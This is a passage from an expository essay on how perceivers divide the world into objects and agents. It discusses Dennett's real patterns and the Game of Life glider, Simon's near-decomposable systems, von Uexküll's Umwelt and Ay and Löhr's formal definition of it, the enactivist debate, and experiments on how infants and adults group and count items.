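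The definition is also too broad. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin can be described more briefly than by listing the tosses, but the shorter description doesn't help predict the eleventh. According to McAllister, Dennett also requires that a real pattern can be projected, or extended to new cases. Dennett does use prediction this way when he dismisses astrology because nobody has ever become rich by betting on its patterns. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a different test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting.

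If the data always favoured one best pattern, perceivers would have less to choose. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review note on Dennett's work, describes a technique that comes close to finding one by constructing the smallest model that has all the predictive power available from a signal. According to the note, nobody had yet proved this model unique. Even a unique model would be best only for perceivers who wanted all that predictive power and had the resources to calculate it, so Jones would go on using his bars.

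### Five cells or one glider

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead, and time advances in steps. A cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and its next state depends on how many of them are live now:

- If exactly two are live, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are live, the cell is live at the next step, whether or not it was before.
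- Otherwise, the cell is dead at the next step.

The arrangement called a glider has five live cells, marked `#` here:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the live cell in the top row dies because it has only one live neighbour, and the leftmost cell of the second row becomes live because it has three. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

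One perceiver follows the cells. She sees nothing move, because cells have fixed places and only switch on and off. A second perceiver follows the glider as a single thing that travels diagonally and changes shape. After eight steps it contains none of the cells it started with, but he still counts it as the same glider.

Suppose both perceivers want to know what the grid will look like after 400 steps. The second divides 400 by four and predicts the same shape 100 cells to the right and 100 cells down. The first gets the same answer, but she has to apply the rules 400 times. Even if she ignores the empty parts of the grid and checks only a square of 25 cells around the live ones at each step, she has to work out 10,000 cell states.

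Dennett's definition doesn't quite explain the second perceiver's advantage. The first perceiver also has a very short description of all 400 steps, since the starting position and the rules determine everything that follows. The second perceiver does less work by using the glider to make predictions. Dennett's story about Jones and Brown allows for this because it includes the effort of making a prediction, but a test that measures only the length of a description wouldn't detect this difference.

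The prediction fails when the glider meets something. An eater is an arrangement of cells that can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. If an eater is in the right position halfway along the path, there will be no glider where the second perceiver expects it after 400 steps. The first perceiver will still be right, because they apply the rules to the eater's cells as well. The second can learn a new rule, that eaters eat gliders, but Dennett points out that rules at this level need qualifications such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". A few live cells left over from an earlier collision can break a glider or an eater.

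The shortcut is safe as long as no cell is within one square of both the glider and some other live cell. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours, so under this condition the glider behaves exactly as it would on an empty grid. Whether the condition holds doesn't depend on who is watching. A perceiver who treated three of the glider's five cells as a unit would get no shortcut, because what those cells do next depends on the other two.

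The glider therefore shows how the world can favour one grouping over another, but it doesn't show that two conflicting divisions can both be correct. The perceivers get the same answer while the glider is alone, but when it meets the eater, only the one who tracks cells is right. The five live cells and the glider both exist, just as a company and its employees do.

### Gaps between agents

The cells of a glider form a unit because they affect each other and nothing else affects them, although no bonds hold them together. Looking for this pattern of influence is a more promising way to find agents and groups than looking for strong bonds, since the members of a committee aren't physically attached.

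The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, applied this idea to societies. We find the parts of a living cell as we find raisins in a cake, by seeing where they are. To find social groups, Simon proposed looking at who interacts with whom. In a chart of who talks to whom, the groups would appear as dense clusters. The two methods usually agree in physics and biology, where things that interact strongly tend to be close together. Nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions because they allow strong interactions over long distances.

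Simon also argued that we should expect the world to contain clusters. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the telephone. One builds stable pieces of about ten parts and joins these into larger pieces, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex things should therefore evolve much faster if they can form from stable parts, and a perceiver who looks for parts in them will often find some.

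This test separates individual people well. When two people talk on the telephone, far more information passes between the parts of each brain than passes down the line. The two people are less separate than a glider on an empty grid is from its surroundings, since a caller can change the other person's mind, but most ways of measuring the separation would still identify two people rather than one.

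Groups are harder because the answer depends on what you measure. An employee may send most of her emails to colleagues, spend most of her evenings with her family and be paid by a head office she has never visited. Charts of emails, time and money would put her in different clusters. Even on a single chart, cutting the weak links and counting each remaining cluster as a group puts each person in only one group. No threshold could therefore yield both the Coca-Cola Company and the American people, which have members in common. Simon himself called it "somewhat arbitrary" where to stop dividing a system into parts, and noted that astronomers sometimes treat a whole star as one elementary unit while some biologists treat a single protein molecule that way.

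Weak links can also have large effects. Simon is known for the idea that many systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within the parts are much stronger than those between them, so researchers can study each part almost on its own over short periods. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linear causes, whose effects are out of proportion to their size, as a problem for this view. A chief executive may write to a distant office only once a year, but a message saying that the office will close matters more than all the conversations there that week. Someone who identified the office as a separate agent by counting conversations would not have predicted the closure.

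Most of the obvious ways to find the chair's edge, such as looking at it, running a hand along it or trying to pick the chair up, give nearly the same result. For a firm, people can measure conversations, payments or the power to close an office and get different boundaries, each of which follows something real. They have to decide which one matters for what they want to predict.

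## The tick's world and its mathematical definition

Someone drawing a boundary around a firm can choose to follow its payments or its conversations. Animals have much less choice, because their sense organs determine which differences in their surroundings they can respond to. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) based his account of animal life on this limitation.

### What a tick responds to

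Von Uexküll's most famous example is a female tick, which *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) follows from mating to death. She is deaf and has no eyes, but her skin senses light, which guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot, burrows in and fills herself with blood. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb up again. Experimenters who gave ticks other fluids behind an artificial membrane found that they would drink any liquid at the right temperature. The tick's blood meal is her last, and afterwards she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

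A forester sees a deer and a dog passing under the twig as different animals, but the tick treats them the same way if both smell of butyric acid and feel warm. Von Uexküll called an animal's own world its *Umwelt*, which is roughly the differences in the world that an organism or agent can register and act on. In another translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake.

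Real ticks respond to more signals than von Uexküll listed. Gela Preisfeld of the University of Wuppertal says that the organs on a tick's front legs also detect ammonia compounds and carbon dioxide, and that ticks like to bite in dark, moist or hairy places. Even a longer list leaves out most of what the forester notices.

People have similar limits. Von Uexküll describes an experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber with the two points of a drawing compass. If you press them against the back of someone's neck, more than a centimetre apart, the person feels two points. If you then move them down the back, keeping them the same distance apart, they seem to draw together until the person feels them in one place. The same person therefore perceives two things or one, depending on where the compass touches the skin. But there are two points throughout, so the experiment supports only the weak reading,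 that perceivers differ in what they represent.

*Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) separates two uses of the word "Umwelt". In the first, an Umwelt is the selection of physical features that an organism's body allows it to perceive and act on, which an outside observer can describe completely. In the second, it is the world of experience that an individual organism constructs for itself. Feiten argues that only the second use captures von Uexküll's project, which attacked the view that animals are machines. The first use is easier to define exactly, though, and it also applies to machines. Dennett used the word in this first sense when he compared the Umwelt of a starfish to the range of situations that a bank of lifts has to distinguish.

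### A loop with four parts

The definition in Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an embodied agent*, is of the selective kind, and it makes no assumption that the agent is conscious. It starts from a loop that connects the world, the agent's sensors, its internal state and its actuators, which are the parts it acts with, such as legs. Time advances in steps, and the same things happen at each step:

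- The state of the world produces a sensor reading.
- The reading and the agent's previous internal state produce a new internal state.
- The new internal state produces an action.
- The action and the current state of the world produce the world's next state.

Ay and Löhr describe each of these links by probabilities, because any of them may involve chance. A noisy sensor, for example, might give the right reading nine times out of ten. If a link involves no chance, a single outcome has probability 1.

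A "world state" here is the complete state of the world at one moment, as an outside observer would describe it. The agent treats two states as the same if it can't tell them apart, even when the observer can. This partitions the set of world states into classes.

Someone who can sort days into three classes, cold, mild and hot, can also tell whether a day is "not hot", because that means it is cold or mild. Ay and Löhr call a set of states a *distinction* if knowing the class of the actual state is always enough to decide whether that state is in the set. An agent with *n* classes can make 2ⁿ distinctions, since it can include or leave out each class.

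Mathematicians call a collection of sets like this a σ-algebra (pronounced "sigma-algebra"). It has to obey three rules:

- It contains the empty set.
- If it contains a set, it also contains the set of all states outside it.
- If it contains a list of sets, even an infinitely long one, it also contains the set of all states that are in at least one of them.

Under the second rule, for instance, anyone who can tell whether it is hot can also tell whether it is not hot. When there are only finitely many classes, you can work out the σ-algebra from the classes and vice versa. With infinitely many, the σ-algebra can contain more information than the classes, so Ay and Löhr base their definition on it.

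### Four states and two animals

Imagine a simplified tick that has only a sense of smell, in a world with four states:

| State | What is under the twig | Butyric acid? | Warmth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mammal | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A scent that a mammal has left in the air | Yes | No |
| 3 | A stone warmed by the sun | No | Yes |
| 4 | Cold ground | No | No |

Four states form 2⁴ = 16 sets. The tick's sensor separates {1,2} from {3,4}, so it can make four distinctions: the empty set, {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,2,3,4}. The empty set and the full set are trivial, because the tick needs no sensor to know that the world is in one of its four states. The set {1}, which means "there is a mammal", is not among the four, so the tick can't yet tell a mammal from a lingering scent.

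A second animal senses only warmth, so it separates {1,3} from {2,4}. Its four distinctions are the empty set, {1,3}, {2,4} and {1,2,3,4}. The two animals share only the trivial distinctions, the empty set and {1,2,3,4}. Each can answer one useful yes-or-no question about the world, which the other cannot answer.

Together, the two readings identify every state. Smell with warmth means state 1, smell without warmth means state 2, and so on. Anyone who had both readings could therefore make all 16 distinctions. But Ay and Löhr caution that this is true only as a matter of logic, because an agent with two sensors does not necessarily have a part that registers when both are active. Two separate animals would also need some way to communicate their readings.

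The tick and the second animal sort the same states differently, but their sortings can be combined into a finer one that keeps the distinctions each animal makes. The example therefore doesn't show that two conflicting divisions can both be correct.

### What the tick learns by dropping

So far the animals have only observed, but now the tick also chooses at each step whether to wait or drop. Waiting leaves the world as it is. If the tick drops in state 1, it lands on the mammal and still smells butyric acid. If it drops in state 2, it falls through the scent to the cold ground, which is state 4. In states 3 and 4, dropping changes nothing.

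Ay and Löhr's definition says that two world states are equivalent for an agent if, for every possible sequence of actions, both starting states give the same probabilities for the whole series of sensor readings. To apply it, compare the readings from each starting state:

- From state 1, the tick smells butyric acid at every step, whatever it does.
- From state 2, it smells butyric acid until the first time it drops, and never again.
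- From states 3 and 4, it never smells anything.

States 1 and 2 are not equivalent, because they lead to different readings if the tick drops immediately. States 3 and 4 are still equivalent. The classes are now {1}, {2} and {3,4}, which gives 2³ = 8 distinctions instead of 4, although the tick's sensor hasn't changed.

The paper also describes how to build up distinctions one step at a time. The procedure starts with {1,2}, the set of states in which there is a smell, and finds the states from which dropping leads to a smell. State 1 is the only one, so {1} is a new distinction, and so is {2}, the rest of {1,2}. Repeating the procedure adds no more distinctions here, because neither waiting nor dropping ever separates states 3 and 4.

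The tick can find out that it was in state 2 only by leaving that state. If the second animal continues to sense only warmth, it and the tick still share no non-trivial distinction, because warmth separates {1,3} from {2,4} and the tick still can't tell state 3 from state 4.

The definition considers every sequence of actions, including those the agent would never perform. A tick that never let go of its twig would still count as able to tell state 1 from state 2. The defined Umwelt is therefore better understood as all the distinctions an agent with this body could make, rather than those it does make. Without sensors, though, an agent has no Umwelt. Ay and Löhr describe a "blind actor" that changes the world, but all its actions lead to the same lack of readings. An agent that senses but can't act may still have an Umwelt.

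The definition also captures little of what the agent is trying to do. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) instead sorts environment states by their effect on the agent's next internal state. Suppose an agent has two memory states and its environment has three states. If the agent enters its first memory state with probability 0.9 after either of the first two environment states, and 0.2 after the third, it can't distinguish the first two. The sorting also depends on the agent's current memory state, so a hungry tick and a well-fed tick could sort the same forest differently. This comes closer to the idea that the division of the world depends on purpose.

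### Differences that only an outsider can see

An outside observer may see a difference that no amount of observing would reveal to the agent. Ay and Löhr's example has five states and an agent that only watches a sensor, which shows either 0 or 1:

| State | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, like a fair coin toss | 2 or 3, with equal chance |
| 2 | Always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Always 1 | 4 |
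| 4 | 0 or 1, like a fair coin toss | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, like a fair coin toss | 5 |

If the world starts in state 4, the agent sees an endless series of coin tosses. It sees the same if the world starts in state 1, because the second reading depends on whether the world went to state 2 or state 3, and those are equally likely. The agent therefore can't tell states 1 and 4 apart, but the outsider can, because he knows that they lead to different states.

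Ay and Löhr prove that, under certain technical conditions, an agent can always suppose that the world works in a simpler way, involving only the agent's own distinctions, and still predict its readings as well as the outsider could. Here the agent could suppose that state 1 leads to state 4, just as state 4 does. It would be wrong, but it could never discover the mistake from its readings. The outsider's division describes the world better but doesn't predict the agent's readings any better.

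The outsider's list of states also needs a source. Von Uexküll held that the surroundings we see around an animal are just our own human Umwelt, and he rejected the belief in one world that contains all living things. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, concludes that, for von Uexküll, scientists have no privileged access to a world independent of minds. Ay and Löhr call their reference world objective only in the sense that it constrains the distinctions any observer can make.

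This more limited sense is enough for the four-state example. A finer list of states doesn't remove the limits we have already found. If a vet split state 1 into "a healthy mammal" and "a sick mammal", there would be five states, but the tick still couldn't tell a warm stone from cold ground. But nothing in the mathematics shows that any list is final.

### Two agents in each other's worlds

So far, the tick and the second animal have appeared only as two sensors that respond to the same states. Ay and Löhr end with a rough sketch of how to treat two complete agents. Each has its own sensors, internal state and actuators, and both act on a common world. Each agent's outer world consists of the common world and the other agent's sensors, internal state and actuators.

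The outer worlds of the tick and the dog overlap, but neither contains the other. Any distinction that both agents can make must be about their common world. When the dog lifts its leg to scratch, the movement belongs to the tick's outer world but not to the dog's, because in the model the dog's actuators are not part of its outer world.

Agents that respond to different things can still agree in practice. If states 2 and 3 never occurred, smell and warmth would always go together, and the tick and the second animal would answer "yes" on the same occasions. Ay and Löhr suggest that agents could reach some consensus by using probabilities in this way to match up their distinctions. They expect the agents' Umwelten to usually be similar rather than identical.

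The sketch assumes that the modeller has already drawn both agents' boundaries.

### Telling states apart is not finding objects

A class such as {1,2} is a set of ways the whole world could be, not an object that the tick recognises. An object is a part of the world in one of those ways. The tick can respond to "there is a smell" without treating anything as the thing that smells, just as the bacterium could find sugar without picking out a cube.

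Ay and Löhr's definition doesn't capture the difference between the glider's two perceivers. Both could see every cell on the grid, so they could tell the same states apart and had the same Umwelt under the definition. But one followed five cells and the other followed one glider, and the claim about objects and agents is about this kind of difference.

The definition sets a limit on counting. If a perceiver can't tell a state with one deer from a state with two, even by moving around and looking again, it can't reliably count the deer. But a perceiver that can tell those states apart might respond to two deer as a herd, as two animals, or just as more food. To find out which, researchers have to study how perceivers group what they sense, as experiments on infants and adults try to do.

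### Bringing forth a world or gaining access to one

Enactivism offers one proposal for how perceivers get from sensing to objects. Enactivist theories treat perceiving as something an organism does rather than something that happens inside it. Evan Thompson and Alva Noë are both enactivists, but they have disagreed about what this activity produces. Thompson, Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch wrote in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that it brings forth a world. Noë held in 2004 that our biology gives us access to the world in a particular way, but that the world's existence doesn't depend on our biology.

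Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, argues that Noë's own theory of perception supports the stronger view. On that theory, perceiving depends on a practical grasp of how sensations change as you move. When your eyes follow a straight line, the stimulation stays the same, but a curved line produces a different pattern. A perceived object is a stable pattern of this kind. Since the pattern includes the perceiver's movements as well as the environment, Thompson concludes that "what gets to be an object depends constitutively on the perceiver". He says the same of colours, shapes and boundaries.

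Thompson contrasts this with the view of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that the stable patterns are in the light and that moving only reveals them. If Gibson were right, it shouldn't matter whether you move yourself or someone moves you in the same way. But Thompson cites work by Mark Wexler that found people judged depth and shape differently when they produced the movement themselves.

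This is good evidence that action affects what people perceive, but it doesn't show that action helps to make the object. Walking to a window lets you see the garden outside, but the garden doesn't depend on your walking. Your eye movements help explain why a taut string looks straight to you, but the string would touch a ruler along its whole length even if nobody looked. Thompson's argument moves from a claim about what counts as an object for perception to a claim about what is an object, and someone who holds Noë's earlier view can accept the first claim and reject the second.

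Thompson would object to comparing perception with the world as it is apart from every perceiver. By "world" he means the setting in which things show up for a living being and matter to it, not the universe that physics describes. He accepts that nature contains our world, but adds that nature is intelligible to us only within that world. In this sense a world depends almost by definition on those who live in it, and much of the disagreement with Noë seems to be about the word "world".

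Thompson also relies on niche construction, the process by which organisms alter their surroundings, as when they build nests and dams. He quotes Ezequiel Di Paolo, who says that a world in this sense is more than an Umwelt, because organisms physically produce it and don't merely interpret what is already there. Organisms do this, but a beaver's dam doesn't depend on who perceives it. Like Microsoft, it would not exist without its makers, but once built, it holds back the water whether or not the beaver perceives it.

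In *The enactive approach* (2021), Noë moves partway towards Thompson. He says he has always resisted the idea of bringing forth a world, because "We make experience, not the world." But he now thinks the difference is not so great, since what we do helps to make our situations what they are, and in that sense alters the world. He concedes that perceivers change things, which he had little reason to deny, but not that there are no objects until somebody perceives them.

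In the same paper, Noë considers a monkey and a person looking at a chair. He says that the very same object activates both their visual systems, but that they can't have the same experience, because chairs have a place in human life that they don't have in a monkey's. Thompson could reply that by saying "the very same object", Noë has already divided the room as a human would. But the chair moves as one piece whether the monkey or the person drags it. This doesn't settle whether the monkey sees one thing or, say, a platform and some sticks to pull on.

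## Groups of dots: experiments on infants and adults

Psychologists work out which units a perceiver uses by testing what it can do, since a monkey can't say whether it sees one chair or a platform and some sticks, and a baby can't say whether it sees eight dots or two clusters. If someone can count or follow the clusters in a display but loses track of the dots, that person is probably using clusters as units. The most informative experiments keep the display nearly the same and change only how its parts go together, for example by adding a thin line between two dots.

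### Infants and clusters

Many studies of infants use habituation. An experimenter shows a baby similar pictures until it loses interest, then shows it something new. If the baby looks for longer again, it has noticed a difference. Starkey and Cooper used this method in 1980 to test whether infants aged four to seven months notice a change in the number of dots.

When the number of objects in a display changes, other things usually change too. Three squares, for instance, have more total edge than two squares of the same size. Feigenson, Carey and Spelke (2002) note that many studies of infants and number did not control for such differences. Clearfield and Mix (1999), in *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants' Discrimination of Small Visual Sets*, separated number from total edge length. They habituated sixteen infants aged six to eight months to either two or three black squares. They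 then alternated two kinds of display, one with the old number of squares but a new total edge length, and one with a new number but the old length. The infants looked longer when the length changed, but not when the number did.

Wynn, Bloom and Chiang (2002) designed a test of clusters that avoids this problem. Five-month-olds watched either two or four clusters of three dots each move around a screen. Then they all saw two new displays, one with two clusters of four dots and one with four clusters of two. Both displays contain eight dots, so infants who were counting dots or responding to the total length of edge would have no reason to look longer at one than the other. The infants looked longer at the display with the unfamiliar number of clusters, which suggests that they were counting clusters.

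The result is surprising because infants in other experiments consistently fail to tell two items from four, though they can tell one from two and eight from sixteen. The usual explanation is that they have one system for up to three items and another for larger numbers, and can't compare across the two. If so, five-month-olds shouldn't have been able to tell two clusters from four. Either clusters are an exception or something else about the displays helped the infants, and more experiments of this kind are needed to find out which.

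Infants don't treat every collection as a unit. *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count* (Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando, 2002) describes Chiang and Wynn's finding that eight-month-olds can track a solid object but not a collection of pieces with the same shape, and reports a similar contrast between solid objects and sand. Chiang and Wynn's infants had seen the collection taken apart, whereas the dots in a moving cluster stay together while the infant watches. Infants may therefore count a collection as one thing only while it holds together. Adults can use the same cue to tell a chair from the floor.

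The units can be actions as well as objects. In *Infants' Individuation and Enumeration of Actions* (Wynn, 1996), six-month-olds watched a puppet jump and could tell two jumps from three. They found this especially easy when the puppet stood still between jumps, which separated the jumps much as empty space separates clusters.

### Joined squares look fewer

Adults can report how many squares they saw, so their mistakes are easier to measure. In *Number estimation relies on a set of segmented objects*, Franconeri, Bemis and Alvarez (2009) showed eighteen undergraduates two displays of squares, each for less than half a second, and asked which contained more squares. In one display, lines joined some or all of the squares into pairs. The other display had the same lines, but with a break in the middle of each. The experimenters told the students to ignore the lines.

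The students could not ignore the connections between squares. If joined squares look fewer, joining should help people when the joined display has fewer squares and mislead them when it has more. After the experimenters excluded three students who couldn't do the task, the rest were right 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 59 per cent in the second. The gap grew with the proportion of squares that were joined, from 9 percentage points when a quarter were joined to 14 when half were, 28 when three-quarters were and 35 when all were.

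The students might have looked at one small part of each display and guessed the rest. To test this, Franconeri and colleagues joined half the squares, scattering the joined ones in some displays and filling two quarters of the screen with them in others. In the second kind of display, a student who looked at only one patch would sometimes see only joined squares and sometimes none, so the students' answers should have varied more. The spread of answers was almost the same for both, which suggests that people group squares across the whole display at once. The experimenters acknowledge that the test can't rule out more complicated ways of sampling.

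A third experiment measured the size of the effect. A computer added or removed unjoined squares until people could no longer tell which display had more. On average, a fully joined display looked as if it had 19 per cent fewer squares, so 48 joined squares looked like about 39. This may be an underestimate, because the procedure gave people one nearly impossible comparison after another and some may have lost interest. The estimate from the first experiment was 32 per cent.

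People who counted only pairs would have seen 24 items, 50 per cent fewer than the 48 squares. Franconeri and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed that the squares were joined and raised their estimates to compensate, or that they had access to both squares and pairs and combined the two. The average of 48 and 24 is 36, which is 25 per cent below the true number and falls between the two measurements. If people did combine the two, their estimates reflected both squares and pairs, so it is misleading to ask which of these they divided the screen into.

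In the last experiment, a line one pixel thick between two circles was enough to join them, and it lowered estimates of number by 18.7 per cent. The effect disappeared when the line had a break at its midpoint and the two halves pointed seven degrees away from each other. Breaking the line this way makes almost no difference to how much of the screen is dark, so people can't have been estimating number from the amount of ink.

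He et al. (2009) also reported that people see fewer items when some are joined. Chesney and Gelman's *Visual nesting impacts approximate number system estimation* (2012) reports that placing some shapes inside others changes people's estimates of how many shapes there are, whatever the total.

In these cases, perceivers divided the display differently from the way the task required, and so got the answer wrong. The concept to count by was "square", and Frege held that once someone has fixed the concept, the count is a fact. Even Franconeri and his co-authors, who had practised and knew exactly what the lines were for, kept underestimating the number of squares.

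People do have some choice about what to count, though. Halberda, Sires and Feigenson (2006), in *Multiple spatially overlapped sets can be enumerated in parallel*, showed ten adults 450 half-second displays of up to 35 dots in as many as six colours, mixed together. People could estimate the number of dots of one colour almost as efficiently as if the others weren't there. So they could count the red dots or the blue dots in the same display, depending on what they wanted to know. This is the clearest example in these experiments of purpose affecting the division. But it works because the dots already differ in colour, and people who wanted to count squares were still influenced by the lines.

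### Following one end of a pair

If joining two dots makes them one unit, it should also be hard to follow one without the other. Scholl, Pylyshyn and Feldman (2001), in *What is a visual object?*, tested this with a task called multiple object tracking. A person sees eight identical squares, four of which are briefly highlighted. All eight then move around unpredictably. When they stop, the person has to point out the original four. Nothing marks those four at the end, so only someone who has kept track of them can do this reliably.

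People are good at following several squares at once when the squares are separate. Scholl and his co-authors then joined each square that people had to follow to one that they had to ignore. In the "rubber bands" version, two parallel lines turned each pair into a single long shape that stretched as its ends moved apart. Every square was still visible and moved as before, but people did much worse. Some other ways of joining the squares left people unable to follow several items at all.

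These displays illustrate the earlier point that telling states of the world apart is different from finding objects in it. A viewer can see both ends of a rubber band and knows at the start of the trial which end to track, but still can't track that end as a separate thing once it moves.

The trouble might instead have come from the rubber bands' stretching. Later work by vanMarle and Scholl found that people struggle to follow shapes that keep stretching and shrinking. Participants identified 89 per cent of ordinary moving squares correctly, but only 69 per cent of rectangles that moved like a slinky, extending one end and then pulling up the other.

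Howe, Incledon and Little (2012) removed the stretching in *Can Attention Be Confined to Just Part of a Moving Object?* Each pair of black discs circled a shared centre at a fixed distance and changed direction at random. A solid bar joined each pair in one version but not in the other. Fifteen people followed four of the eight discs for seven seconds after the highlighting ended. They did much worse with the bars, so joining discs makes tracking harder even when nothing stretches. The bars did not make the task impossible, since people still did better than if they had followed one disc and guessed the rest.

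The same paper raises doubts about one of the original findings. Scholl and colleagues had found that people did almost as well when a single thin line joined each pair of squares into a dumbbell, identifying 84 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 92 per cent when the squares were separate. Scholl's team suggested that a dumbbell's ends are easy to tell from its bar, which lets a person attend to one end alone. Howe and colleagues tested this idea by making the bars white and leaving the discs black. People did better than with black bars, but they still got only 80 per cent right, against 96 per cent with no bars. When Howe's team made dumbbells of their own, people again did clearly worse than with separate discs. Hiding the middle of each bar behind a small grey square made no difference. People saw the grey squares as lying over the bars, so they presumably still saw each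 bar as continuous.

The main result has therefore held up, but not the claim that dumbbells barely affect performance. People do worse with some ways of joining two things than with others, but seeing exactly where one part ends doesn't let them treat it as a separate object.

### Knowing the group without knowing its members

Someone who glances at a bowl of cherries may know roughly how big they are without being able to describe any particular cherry. Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, tested this with sets of spots. He showed people 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots in four different sizes for half a second, followed by one or two test spots.

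Ariely first asked whether a test spot had been in the set. His two observers answered "yes" more often to sizes within the set's range than to sizes outside it, but within the range they couldn't tell members from non-members. They failed even with only four spots, whose sizes differed by at least 18 per cent, about three times the smallest difference people can usually notice. When Ariely showed two test spots and asked which one had been a member, the observers did only slightly better than chance.

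He then showed them the same sets and asked whether a test spot was larger or smaller than the average. They were accurate to within about 6 to 12 per cent, and to within 4 to 6 per cent when the spots in a set were more similar. Adding more spots didn't make them less accurate, though we would expect it to if they had to work out each size in turn.

Averaging cancels out errors, so a person who saw every spot indistinctly would still judge the average better than any single spot. Ariely simulated such a person to see whether this could explain his results. The simulation matched people's judgements of the average only if each spot's size was wrong by about 12 per cent, and their poor judgements of members only if it was wrong by 40 per cent. Since no single figure fits both, he concluded that people form a representation of the set and discard most of what they knew about its members.

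Ariely had only two observers, and Myczek and Simons have offered a simpler explanation. In *Better than average* (2008), they used experiments and simulations to show that people could produce the existing results on average size by paying close attention to only some of the items. Someone who did this would perceive a sample of the items and never the group as a unit. Myczek and Simons say their evidence doesn't rule out that people perceive the whole set. The sampling explanation also has some difficulty with the sets of four, because a person who looked closely at two of the four spots should recognise those two afterwards, unless they forgot the sizes as soon as they had averaged them.

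Infants' memory for hidden toys shows a similar loss of detail. In *Social knowledge facilitates chunking in infancy*, Stahl and Feigenson (2014) describe a task in which an experimenter hides toys in a box and lets the infant retrieve them. Infants who have found two of three toys keep searching for the third. But when the box held four toys, they stop searching no matter how many they have found. They succeed with four if they first see the toys in two separate pairs. The toys and their number are the same both times, so the grouping must explain the improvement. Stahl and Feigenson report that knowledge about social relations can also help infants form groups.

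Infants who group objects into pairs can keep track of more objects, but know less about what each one is. Kibbe and Feigenson (2016) showed infants toys in consistent pairs so that they could learn which toys went together. The infants could then remember that there were four hidden toys, but didn't notice when two of the four secretly changed shape and colour. They did notice such changes in smaller sets.

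### One display and perceivers of different ages

In most of these experiments, the psychologist changed the display and people's performance changed with it. But the weak reading is about whether different perceivers divide the same display differently. Adults don't seem to differ much in how they see joined dots, since a one-pixel line affected students and experimenters alike. However, most of these adults were students with similar eyes and training, and Ariely tested only two people, so infants make a better comparison.

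The caption of Macmillan's *Object segregation* describes a 1983 experiment by Kellman and Spelke in which infants watched a rod move from side to side behind a block that hid its middle, so that only the two ends showed. Once bored with this display, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, which suggests that they had seen a single rod behind the block. When the rod stayed still, they looked equally long at both, as if they hadn't settled whether there was one rod or two.

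When the rod is still, an adult can use other clues, such as whether its two ends match in colour and line up. *Gestalt relations and object perception*, a study of how sensitivity to such clues develops, notes that young infants make little use of them. They see two moving ends as one object just as readily when the ends differ in colour and texture and don't line up. An infant and an adult can therefore reach different conclusions about the same motionless display.

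By eight months, infants also use what they know about support. Xu and colleagues (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, describe an experiment by Needham and Baillargeon in which a box and a cylinder touched. When the cylinder hung in mid-air beside the box, the infants treated the two as parts of one object, since nothing else could have been holding the cylinder up.

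Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' metaphysics*, studied another clue, the kind of thing an object is. A toy duck comes out from the left side of a screen and goes back behind it, and then a ball comes out from the right side and goes back. The two are never in view at once. An adult concludes that there are two toys, because ducks don't turn into balls. Twelve-month-olds do the same, and look longer if the screen comes down and there is only one toy. Ten-month-olds don't, although they can use place and movement to work out how many objects there are. Even four-month-olds can do this. If they see an object come out from behind one screen and then an identical object come out from behind another, but nothing crosses the gap between the screens, they conclude that there must be two objects.

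Other methods give the same result for twelve-month-olds. Wagner and Carey (2003) describe a study in which infants of that age saw toys come out of a box one at a time and then reached into the box for them. How many times they reached depended on the toys' kinds. Wagner and Carey also report that naming the toys affects how nine-month-olds perform in Xu and Carey's task, so the age at which infants succeed isn't fixed. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in infancy*, tested infants from seven and a half months old and argued that they can use differences in appearance when the task is less demanding. The two sides disagree about how early infants have the ability and what form it takes, but both accept that infants rely on movement from a very young age.

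These results support the weak reading, since a ten-month-old and a twelve-month-old can watch the same events and expect different numbers of toys. They don't support the middle reading, on which several divisions are equally correct. There are two toys behind the screen, so the younger infant is wrong to accept one, and anyone can lift the block to find out whether there is one rod or two. Infants also come to expect two toys as they get older. This change would be surprising if each division suited its own perceiver's needs equally well, but we would expect it if the older infants had learned more about toys.

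### Helpful puppets and shared costs

Infants can also use behavior to judge how many agents there are. In one experiment in *Examining Infants' Individuation of Others by Sociomoral Disposition*, infants saw a puppet help someone open a box and then saw an identical-looking puppet hinder that person. They never saw both puppets together. How long they then looked at one puppet or at two suggested that they expected two. The infants showed no such expectation when both actions were helpful or both were unhelpful, so they weren't just counting actions.

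The infants could not have used colour or shape to tell whether there was one puppet or two, so they must have relied on behaviour. A baby who expects a helper to keep helping has a reason to attribute the hindering to someone else. This inference can be wrong, because the same person can be kind and spiteful on the same day.

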